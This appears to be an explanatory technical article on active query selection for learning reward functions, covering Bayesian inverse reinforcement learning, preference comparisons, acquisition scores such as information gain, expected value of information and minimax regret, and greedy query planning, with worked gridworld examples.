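# Active query selection for reducing uncertainty about rewards

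## What a query about rewards is and how an answer narrows the possibilities

Active query selection is a family of methods in which a machine (the learner) that is learning what a person wants also chooses what to ask that person. The learner represents what the person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, on the assumption that the person wants the largest total. A query is anything the learner asks for, such as a demonstration of a task or a judgement about which of two behaviours is better. One reason to choose queries carefully is that good answers take up people's time. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give another in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is that the risky situations in which a system most needs to behave well may be rare in the demonstrations people happen to give.

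### A small world with unknown rewards

Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Reaching the goal cell gives a reward of +100 and ends the trip. Each ordinary cell has a reward of −1. The other cells hold mud, water or lava, and each of these terrains has its own unknown reward between −100 and 0. The learner is given this range and the rest of the board, and it tries to estimate the three unknown rewards by observing an expert's moves.

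Such a board is a simple case of a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. The model has states (here the cells), actions (the moves), dynamics (the possibly random rules for how actions lead from one state to the next), a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a 100-point goal five steps away is worth about 59 points. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

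One more quantity comes up constantly. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Ordinary planning computes $Q^*$ and the best policy from a known reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

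### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Suppose a single mud cell lies on the straight line to the goal, and stepping around it means crossing three ordinary cells instead. If we ignore discounting, which matters little on a trip this short, the detour loses 3 points and the direct route loses whatever the penalty for mud is. If an expert who never makes mistakes takes the detour, the reward for mud must be −3 or less, but it could be −4 or −90. Watching the same expert repeat the walk would not narrow this range.

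Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give an example with more possible explanations. Their expert keeps returning to a state from which the preferred action leads at random to one of three states. The expert may value the first, the second or the third of these, and its behaviour would be the same in each case.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and they worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Write the reward function as a list $R$ with one number per state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

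$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state for an agent that follows $\pi$. The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the next-state probabilities when the agent follows $\pi$ and when it takes action $a$, respectively. The condition therefore means that the agent cannot increase its expected return in any state by departing from $\pi$ for one step.

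If every entry of $R$ is zero, the left side is zero, so the condition holds for any policy in any environment. Every behaviour is then equally good. The all-zero reward is therefore always a possible explanation of what the expert did, and Amin and Singh point out that no number of further experiments can rule it out. Other changes to the rewards also leave the best behaviour the same, such as multiplying them all by a positive number, or potential shaping, which adds value along a path and later takes it back.

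When many reward functions could explain an observed policy, Ng and Russell's algorithms choose the one that separates that policy most sharply from other policies. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an adjustable penalty also favours rewards that are zero in most states. This gives a usable answer but discards the information an active learner needs most, which is what other reward functions remain possible. Without it, the learner cannot tell which questions are worth asking.

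### Two ways to keep track of what remains possible

The simpler record is the consistent set, which contains all reward functions that the answers so far have not ruled out. In the mud example, it begins as the interval from −100 to 0, and the detour trims it to the interval from −100 to −3, removing 3 per cent of the possibilities. If avoiding the mud had required a detour about fifty cells long, the same kind of answer would have cut the interval in half. Where the cut falls depends on the question, which the learner can choose.

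The geometry is similar with more unknowns. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each preference for one path over another confines the weights to one side of a flat boundary through the space of possible weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a gridworld containing a rug, where the three unknown weights concern walking on the rug, dirtying it and reaching the goal. A person's preference for a path that avoids the rug over one that crosses it rules out half of the space. But both paths end at the goal, so the answer gives no information about how much the goal matters. Amin and Singh build the set for Ng and Russell's condition in the same way. Each observed policy adds linear constraints, and the learner keeps the reward functions that satisfy all of them.

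The weakness of a consistent set is that it assumes every answer is correct. A single mistake by the person can permanently remove the true reward function from the set.

The alternative is a probability distribution. The learner starts with a prior $P(r)$, which says how plausible each reward function was before any answers, and after seeing data $D$ it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(D)}$$

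The result is the posterior. The likelihood, $P(D \mid r)$, is the probability that a person with reward function $r$ would have answered this way. To specify it, the learner needs a model of how people answer.

### How the learner assumes people answer

The usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's scaled value. Ramachandran and Amir used this form in the first Bayesian treatment of IRL. For a set of demonstrated state-action pairs it reads

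$$P(D \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

where $Q^*$ is the one that belongs to the candidate $r$. Multiplying the terms together presupposes that the expert follows one fixed policy throughout and does not, for example, change tactics in the light of what happened earlier.

For comparisons between two paths $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ the same idea gives the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s:

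$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(\xi)$ is the total reward along the path. The model depends only on the difference between the two totals, which is why the goal dropped out of the rug example. The same model is standard in training language models, where the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in general, comparisons can identify differences in reward but never its absolute level.

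The parameter $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. If one path is 2 points better than another, a person with $\beta = 0.5$ prefers it 73 per cent of the time and a person with $\beta = 2$ does so 98 per cent of the time. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the person stops making mistakes and each answer becomes a hard constraint, leaving only the consistent set. The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ predicts the same behaviour. Most work on IRL assumes that $\beta$ is known.

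Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available. Of the distributions over choices that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, meaning it adds the least extra structure. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. This derivation makes the model a sensible default, but it is not evidence that people really err in this pattern.

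The same paper treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. A comparison shows the person two options, while a demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person might have taken, which are never listed. This makes a demonstration more informative but also riskier, because the learner can be wrong about which alternatives the person had in mind.

### One update by hand

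In the earlier example of a mud cell on the way to the goal, the learner shows a person two routes and asks which is better. One goes straight through the mud, and the other avoids it by crossing three ordinary cells instead. The value of $\beta$ is 0.5. The learner considers four reward functions, each with a prior probability of 0.25. In three of them, an ordinary cell is worth −1 point and the mud cell is worth −1, −4 or −9. The fourth gives zero reward everywhere.

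| Candidate | Muddy route minus dry route | Chance of answering "dry" | Before | After "dry" | After "muddy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud −1 | +2 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Mud −4 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mud −9 | −6 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In the third row, if mud is worth −9, the dry route is 6 points better. $\beta$ times 6 is 3, so a person with these rewards answers "dry" with probability $\sigma(3)$, or about 0.95. Multiplying each row's chance by its prior of 0.25 and adding the four products gives 0.586, the overall probability of the answer "dry". The third candidate's share of that total is $0.25 \times 0.95 / 0.586$, or about 0.41.

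A consistent set would have eliminated the first candidate and kept the other three. The posterior only lowers that candidate's probability from 0.25 to 0.11, because if mud really is worth −1, this person would still answer "dry" about one time in four. The two methods also treat the all-zero reward differently. No consistent set can eliminate it, but under the Boltzmann model it implies that the person would choose either route with equal probability, so its probability will approach zero if the person keeps favouring the better route.

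The learner can fill in the last two columns before it asks anything, because it can compute how probable each answer is and what the posterior would be after either one. All methods of scoring queries depend on these calculations. The most common score is information gain, which is the expected drop in the posterior's entropy.

Four candidate reward functions can be checked by hand, but real problems have far too many to list, and testing one against a demonstration means solving a planning problem to compute its $Q^*$. Ramachandran and Amir sampled from the posterior by a random walk through reward functions, updating the previous optimal policy after each step instead of planning from scratch. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep a distribution over $Q^*$ and compute the reward from it in one step, without planning,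 by rearranging the Bellman equation. Theirs is the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, and two of its test tasks are Atari games. Earlier methods that kept a full posterior worked only on finite problems or those with a handful of dimensions.

### What a learner can ask

The literature works mainly with five kinds of query.

- The learner names a state and asks which action the person would take there.
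- It names a starting state and asks for a full demonstration from that point. For a task like driving, Bajgar and colleagues argue, it is more natural for a person to drive for a while in a simulator than to label a pile of unrelated snapshots.
- It shows two behaviours and asks for a comparison.
- It offers several reward functions and asks which would lead to the best behaviour in a given environment.
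- It chooses the environment itself, or its dynamics, and watches what the expert does there. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method of this type, which first goes through the available dynamics in rotation and then selects those expected to expose the parts of the reward that remain poorly determined.

The choice among reward functions is the least familiar of these. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, explain it with a flight-booking assistant. Alice likes cheap flights, but she would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the assistant's reward function until it books the best flight available, a 7-dollar nonstop, then stops without noticing that she never mentioned overnight flights. The learner then asks her to choose between two reward functions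 that both ignore layovers. One would book a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. Alice would never book either flight herself, but her choice of the second reward function reveals that she prefers not to fly overnight.

A demonstration shows what the person thinks best but leaves the order of everything below it largely open. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the volume of reward weights that remain consistent with different types of feedback in a small environment. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest volume, because each one implies many constraints and a comparison supplies just one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest volume, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones. The analysis assumes that every answer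 is error-free and that a demonstration takes the same effort as a comparison. In practice a demonstration usually takes more effort, so the advantage of demonstrations at five pieces of feedback is probably smaller than this result suggests.

### Knowing the reward and acting well

Ramachandran and Amir distinguished two purposes of IRL. In reward learning, the goal is to learn the reward function itself, as when a scientist wants to know what motivates an animal. In apprenticeship learning, the reward function is a means to a policy that performs well, and the natural measure of failure is regret, the value lost by following the learner's policy instead of the best policy under the true reward. They also proved that, for apprenticeship learning, the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward function has the lowest expected loss, so a learner that has to act now can plan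 as if that average were the true reward.

Before the query, the muddy route is on average 1.25 points worse than the dry one, so the learner should go around the mud. If the answer is "dry", the average gap widens to about 2.5 points and the learner should still go around. If the answer is "muddy", the muddy route becomes about half a point better on average, and the learner should walk straight across. The query is worth asking because one of its answers would change the route. If no answer could change the route, the query might still teach the learner a lot about mud, but it would not improve the learner's performance on this board.

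An example in the appendix of Bajgar and colleagues' 2025 paper shows the difference between learning to act well and learning the reward function. In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second is worth 1. In another state, each action is worth either 2 or 3, and the learner does not know which is better. An apprentice gains nothing from asking about the first state because it already knows what to do there. A learner that wants the reward function still needs to find out whether the first action is worth 5 or 7. Watching the expert would hardly help, because with $\beta = 2$ the expert takes that action more than 99.9 per cent of the time in either case. Comparing the action with an outcome worth 6 would be far more informative. The learner's purpose can therefore change the kind of question it should ask as well as the state it should ask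 about.

Other papers also argue against reducing uncertainty for its own sake. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a learner which only tries to reduce its uncertainty about the reward may waste queries on information that does not help it find an optimal policy. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) treats low posterior entropy as one possible goal among several.

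How much the distinction matters depends on the environment. In Bajgar and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a learner that sought information about the reward and one that sought information about its own regret did about equally well by both measures on an 8-by-8 board where the agent could start anywhere. The two learners' results differed on a 10-by-10 board with only two possible starting cells. Much of that board hardly affected the agent's journeys, and a learner that gave more weight to the cells its policy would visit reached lower regret.

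## How a candidate query is scored

The learner's forecast of how a person will answer is an average over the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If $x$ is the query, $y$ an answer and $D$ the data so far, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid D)\,P(y \mid r, x)$$

In the mud example, this forecast gave the answer "dry" a probability of 0.586. An acquisition function turns such forecasts into one score per query, and the learner asks the query with the highest score. Volume removal and information gain measure how much a query narrows down the reward function. Expected value of information and regret-based scores measure how much the query could improve what the learner does.

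### Volume removal

If people never made mistakes, each answer would eliminate some candidate rewards outright, and a good query would eliminate about half of the probability whichever way the person answered. Volume removal extends this idea to people who do make mistakes. The learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with that reward would give the answer, and it skips the step in Bayes' rule that rescales the results to add up to 1. After answer $y$ they add up to $p(y \mid x)$, so the answer has removed $1 - p(y \mid x)$. The average over the possible answers is

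$$\mathrm{VR}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - p(y \mid x)\big) = 1 - \sum_y p(y \mid x)^2$$

With $K$ possible answers, this score reaches its maximum of $1 - 1/K$ when all of them are equally probable. This can happen because the learner has no idea which reward is the true one or because the person has no basis for choosing, and the score is the same in both cases.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query made up of identical options is a global optimum of volume removal. Any answer to such a query halves the weight of every candidate reward, so half the volume disappears, but rescaling the weights restores the learner's original probabilities. Nearly identical options are almost as uninformative. In their example, a household robot is learning how fast it should move and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume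 removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half but is nearly impossible to answer.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier research. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation being so difficult that search methods usually stopped at a local optimum, which could be more informative than the useless global one.

### Information gain

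Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely rewards has 2. Information gain is the entropy that the learner expects an answer to remove from the posterior:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H(r) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(r \mid y)\big]$$

where every term is conditional on $D$. In this form, the learner has to compute a new posterior for every possible answer. An easier form follows from writing the joint uncertainty about the reward and the answer in two ways:

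$$H(r) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y \mid r, x)\big] \;=\; H(y \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(r \mid y)\big]$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y \mid r, x)\big]$$

A candidate query's score is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the learner knew the reward. That remaining entropy comes from the person's unreliability, and the learner can't gain information from it. Subtracting it leaves only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the reward.

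Suppose four rewards are equally likely. On query A, two of them favour the first option and two favour the second, and people give the answer that matches their reward 95 per cent of the time. Query B shows two identical options.

| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of each answer | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Expected volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
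| Average entropy if the reward were known | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |

The original definition gives the same result for query A. After either answer, two rewards have a probability of 0.475 each and the other two 0.025 each. The entropy of that posterior is 1.29 bits, 0.71 bits less than the initial 2 bits.

In practice the learner approximates the posterior with a sample of $M$ reward functions, $r_1, \dots, r_M$, and Bıyık and colleagues estimate the score from that sample:

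$$\mathrm{IG}(x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_y \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid r_i, x)\,\log_2 \frac{M\,P(y \mid r_i, x)}{\sum_{j} P(y \mid r_j, x)}$$

The amount of computation grows at the same rate as for volume removal, so the better score costs about the same.

Information gain and volume removal were compared on four simulated tasks: controlling a simple linear system, driving next to another car, tossing objects into baskets, and reaching among obstacles with a robot arm. Each task used 100 random reward functions, and each query was chosen from 500,000 candidates. Learning the reward took fewer queries with information gain on all four tasks. Adding an "About Equal" answer helped volume removal, because queries with identical options then no longer maximize its score, but information gain still performed better. The simulated users made errors in exactly the pattern the learner assumed, so these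 results show the scores under favourable conditions.

The same paper tested the scores on people. Fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve worked with a physical robot. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On driving and tossing, they could also tell the options apart more often with these questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain. The groups were small, but the results agree with the theory.

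### Expected value of information

Information gain counts every bit equally, whether or not it bears on a decision. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person and can ask the person to rate each item. The robot has only four moves, and the two routes that might be best both pick up the cherry and miss the pear. To choose between them, the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn, whereas learning the whole reward function would require ratings for all four items.

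A query can be much more informative than it is useful, as in this made-up example. Suppose one route collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The cherry is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 1 to 8, the apple is worth 2 or 6, and the corn is worth 3 or 5. Ratings are error-free.

- A rating of the cherry provides 3 bits but cannot change the route, so it is worth nothing to the robot.
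- A rating of the apple provides 1 bit and settles the choice. Without it, the robot expects 4 points from either the apple or the corn. With it, the robot takes the apple when it is worth 6 and otherwise takes the corn, for an average of 5, so the rating is worth 1 point.
- A rating of the corn also provides 1 bit but is worth only half a point, because the robot might still choose the wrong item.

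Information gain would put the cherry first. The expected value of information would put the apple first. It is the average value of the best policy after the answer minus the value of the best policy now:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi \mid D, y\big] \;-\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi \mid D\big]$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward. Cohn, Durfee and Singh call this score Expected Myopic Gain in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, and use it to choose the state in which to ask for a human operator's preferred action. To keep the computation manageable, they use Ramachandran and Amir's result that the best policy for a posterior is the best policy for its average reward. The learner then solves one planning problem for each possible answer, rather than one for each possible reward.

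In the mud example, only the answer "muddy" would change the route. It has a probability of 0.414 and would put the muddy route about 0.48 points ahead, so the query is worth 0.414 × 0.48, or about 0.2 points. Because the score has the same units as the reward, the learner can compare it with the penalty for taking up someone's time. Information gain for the same query is about 0.21 bits, and the theory gives no rate for converting bits to points.

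The drawback of computing a query's expected value is the amount of planning it takes. In a simulated driving task, Cohn and colleagues could evaluate a query about 200 times faster with a simpler score, which measures only how uncertain the best action is. They also combined the two methods. The learner ranked 16 random queries by the simpler score, then used the remaining time to compute the expected value of the highest-ranked ones. When choosing a single query, this combination matched or beat both methods at every time limit they tried.

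### Scores built from regret

Other methods compare policies that might turn out to be best and look for a query that would separate them. The score in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* works in two steps. The learner draws reward functions from the posterior and plans for each one, which yields a list of plausibly optimal policies. It finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the query with the greatest information gain about that difference:

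$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y \mid x, D\big)$$

where $G(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ and $I$ denotes information gain. The cherry contributes equally to both routes, so it cancels out. The paper considers and rejects a more obvious target, which is information about which policy is optimal. Keeping a probability distribution over all policies is usually infeasible, and a learner with that target could also spend queries on deciding between two policies of almost equal value.

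Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, score comparisons between two paths. They work with costs instead of rewards, and the unknowns are the weights $w$ that a person puts on different features of a path. Let $P$ be the best path under weights $w_P$, and $Q$ the best path under weights $w_Q$. If the learner settles on $P$ but the true weights are $w_Q$, its regret is the ratio

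$$\rho(w_P, w_Q) = \frac{\text{cost of } P \text{ under } w_Q}{\text{lowest possible cost under } w_Q}$$

The learner shows the pair of paths that maximises

$$P(w_P \mid D)\,P(w_Q \mid D)\,\big[\rho(w_P, w_Q) + \rho(w_Q, w_P)\big]$$

A high-scoring pair consists of two paths that could each plausibly be optimal, where mistaking one for the other would lead to a much higher path cost. People also tend to find it easy to tell apart paths that differ greatly in cost. Adding the same fixed cost to every path changes the ratios between path costs, even though it changes no one's preferences.

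Wilde and colleagues tested this regret score against the information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues, using simulated users and 200 runs per task. In the driving task, information gain recovered the weights more accurately, but after ten questions the two methods produced equally good driving. In the third task, a mobile robot crossed a space in which the user had marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable. Neither method learned the 19 unknown weights well, but using the regret score led to the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. After eight questions, the paths learned through information gain were still about 15 per cent worse than the best ones on average.

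The value of this focus depends on where the learner will use what it has learned. In driving, the features, such as speed and lane-keeping, matter in every scene. Error in the learned path on one scene correlated strongly with error on new scenes (0.92), while error in the weights correlated weakly (0.28). For the mobile robot, each weight concerned one area of the map, and neither error predicted how the robot would do with a different start and goal, so a learner that asks only about what matters for one route may need to ask more questions for another.

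### Minimax regret without probabilities

All the scores so far need a posterior. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, need only a consistent set. Let $C$ be that set, and let $V^\pi(r)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the reward is $r$. They define their criterion in three steps:

$$R(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(r) - V^\pi(r)$$

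$$MR(\pi) = \max_{r \in C} R(\pi, r), \qquad MMR = \min_\pi MR(\pi)$$

The first line is the regret of a policy under one particular reward. $MR$ is the policy's highest regret across all the rewards still in the set. The learner adopts the policy with the lowest $MR$, and that lowest value is $MMR$. If $MMR$ is 2, no other policy can be more than 2 points better, whichever reward in the set is the true one. The learner can also use $MMR$ to decide when to stop asking queries.

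Suppose the learner knows only that the reward for mud lies between −100 and 0, and that a detour around it has a reward of −3. Going straight through could turn out to be 97 points worse than the detour, while the detour could be at most 3 points worse. The learner therefore takes the detour, which has a worst-case regret of 3.

To reduce this number, the learner asks bound queries such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least −50?" Decision analysts can pose these as a choice between two outcomes, one of them a gamble, so the person does not have to name a number. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for picking the state and action to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the pair whose reward has the widest remaining range. "Current solution" multiplies each range by how often the learner's policy, or the rival policy it compares worst against, would visit that pair. Both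 rules then ask about the midpoint of the range.

The rules were tested on 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Under the current-solution rule, worst-case regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The learner then had a provably optimal policy, even though the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8 per cent of their original total length. The rule that halves the largest gap cut that length to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, the current-solution rule brought regret almost to zero by asking about only 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs.

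These results strongly suggest that a learner can act optimally without knowing most of the reward function. However, the method assumes that every answer is correct, and noisy answers are left to future work. Exact computation was feasible only for small problems, although an approximation kept the average error well under 10 per cent. Asking about midpoints can also waste questions. If mud is really worth −1, the learner in the example would need six answers to be certain that it should walk straight across, whereas asking whether mud is worth at least −3 would have been enough on its own.

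### Why the learner chooses one query at a time

Ideally, the learner would plan a whole sequence of queries, with each one depending on the answers before it, but the number of possible plans is enormous. With 100 candidate queries and two possible answers to each, a three-question plan specifies one first question, a second question for each of the two possible answers, and a third for each of the four possible pairs of answers. That makes seven choices, so there are $100^7$ possible plans. Choosing one query at a time requires only 100 scores per question. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library that implements most of the scores for comparisons, notes that finding the best adaptive sequence is NP-hard and that methods in the literature therefore choose queries greedily, one step at a time.

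The greedy rule comes with a guarantee when the score has diminishing returns. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. A function $f$ on sets is submodular if adding an item $e$ to a small set $A$ helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B)$$

The area covered by a group of sensors has diminishing returns, since a sensor adds less new area when it overlaps with more sensors already in place. If a function $f$ has diminishing returns, never decreases as items are added, and is zero for the empty set, then choosing $k$ items greedily achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the value of the best set of $k$ items.

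In query selection, unlike sensor placement, the learner sees each answer before choosing the next query. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extended the guarantee to this setting. The extended guarantee requires that a query's expected benefit never rise, whatever else the learner observes. If this condition holds, $\ell$ greedy queries achieve at least $1 - e^{-\ell/k}$ of the expected value of the best adaptive plan with $k$ queries. This lower bound is 86 per cent when $\ell = 2k$ and 95 per cent when $\ell = 3k$. A weaker guarantee holds if the learner only approximately maximises the score at each step.

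The volume removed by error-free answers meets this condition. When answers are error-free and each question has two possible answers, information gain ranks queries in the same order as volume removed, because both scores are highest when the split is most even. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) reports that a greedy learner of this kind, with a suitably adjusted prior, can identify the true hypothesis in an expected number of queries that is at most the optimum times a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Finding a plan that is guaranteed to do substantially better is NP-hard.

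The theoretical guarantees are weaker when answers are noisy. Bıyık and colleagues prove that information gain is submodular for lists of queries fixed in advance. They use this property to derive a stopping rule, under which the learner stops as soon as no query's information gain exceeds its assigned cost in bits. Their proof does not cover a learner that chooses later queries based on earlier answers, and the rule can fail for such a learner.

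Suppose a person cares about either speed or comfort, with equal probability, and has one of two preferences about whichever it is. If asked about the other, they answer at random. A question about either topic therefore provides 0.5 bits of information. Asking first which topic matters provides 0.28 bits if the answer is 80 per cent reliable, and a follow-up about the topic the person named then provides 0.8 bits. If the penalty is 0.3 bits for asking which topic matters and 0.55 bits for a question about either topic, no single question provides enough information to offset its penalty, so a learner following the rule stops. Asking the two questions in sequence would have provided 1.08 bits for a total penalty of 0.85 bits.

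### When looking one step ahead misleads

A learner that looks only one query ahead can miss queries that are useful only in combination, which is easiest to see with expected value of information. Suppose route A is 5 points better than route B on average, and two unknown features of the person's reward each shift the comparison by 3 points, in either direction with equal probability. After learning about one feature, the learner would still expect A to be at least 2 points better, so neither query has any value by itself. But in one case out of four, both features shift the comparison towards B, which is then 1 point better. Asking about both therefore gains a quarter of a point on average, but a learner that looks one step ahead would ask about neither.

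Golovin and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss is far larger. In one version, any of 1,024 numbered policies could be the best, and each is best under two reward functions, labelled 0 and 1. One query reveals the label. Ten others each reveal whether a particular binary digit of the best policy's number matches the label. These eleven answers together identify the best policy, but no single one gives any information about it. The other useful queries each check one policy, such as "Is it number 37?" A learner that greedily maximises information about the best policy will choose these, and will need about 512 of them on average. Maximising expected value of information fails in the same way if all wrong policies are equally bad.

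A learner that sought information about the full reward function would do well here, because each of the eleven queries provides one bit about it. The same paper gives an example in which that learner does badly. Only one of $n$ hypotheses would change the decision, and a single query would reveal whether it is true, but the learner may first check the others one at a time, which takes about $n/2$ queries. Choosing queries for their effect on the decision avoids irrelevant questions, but it can also undervalue a question that only becomes useful later.

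Golovin and colleagues propose a score that avoids both problems. It links every pair of hypotheses that call for different decisions and weights each link by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. An answer cuts a link if it rules out at least one end, and the learner asks the query it expects to cut the most weight. A label query now counts as progress because it eliminates one end of many links. The score has diminishing returns in the adaptive sense, which Golovin and colleagues use to prove that the expected cost of the queries chosen this way stays close to the optimum.

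Two later papers identify conditions under which greedy selection works or fails when answers are noisy. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedily maximizing information gain is close to optimal if the possible outcomes remain sufficiently distinguishable despite the noise. It also gives examples in which the outcomes are too hard to distinguish and the rule fails to select informative tests. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) shows that a greedy rule can perform arbitrarily badly when several tests together reveal much more than the sum of what each reveals alone.

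Experiments suggest that the losses are usually much smaller than in these worst cases. Cohn and colleagues tested their one-step value score on a 21-by-21 board with 2,500 possible reward functions. They compared it with a score based on uncertainty about the best action, which takes less computation. The value score is optimal for a single query, and it led after the first query at every discount factor they tried. At a discount factor of 0.99, the uncertainty score overtook it on the fourth and fifth queries. At 0.999, where almost all the value came from finding the best place to stay, the value score was ahead again.

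## Choosing which comparisons to ask

A score can rank candidate queries, but the learner still has to find candidates, show them to a person and use the answers. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), by Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan and colleagues, is the historical starting point for comparisons of robot behaviour. Most later work keeps the paper's query loop and changes how the learner finds queries, what answers people can give, or what the learner knows at the start.

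### The basic loop

The loop assumes that the reward for a whole trajectory $\xi$, meaning a sequence of states and actions, is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

For a car, the features $\Phi$ might be its speed, its heading, and its distances from the lane centre and from other cars. An engineer supplies the features, so the learner only has to find the weights $w$. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which trajectory is better, so the learner considers only weight vectors of length 1 or less. It then repeats four steps:

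1. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the posterior.
2. Search for the pair of trajectories with the highest score, using the sample to predict how the person would answer.
3. Show the person both trajectories and record which one they prefer.
4. Update the posterior.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the person prefers A is $\sigma(w \cdot \psi)$, where $\psi = \Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B)$. Suppose A scores 2 units higher than B on speed and 1 unit lower on distance from other cars. A person whose weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for distance picks A 60 per cent of the time. A person with weights of 0.28 and 0.96 picks it 40 per cent of the time, so one answer does little to show which weights a person has. If the trajectories differed twice as much on both features, the first person would pick A 69 per cent of the time and the second 31 per cent.

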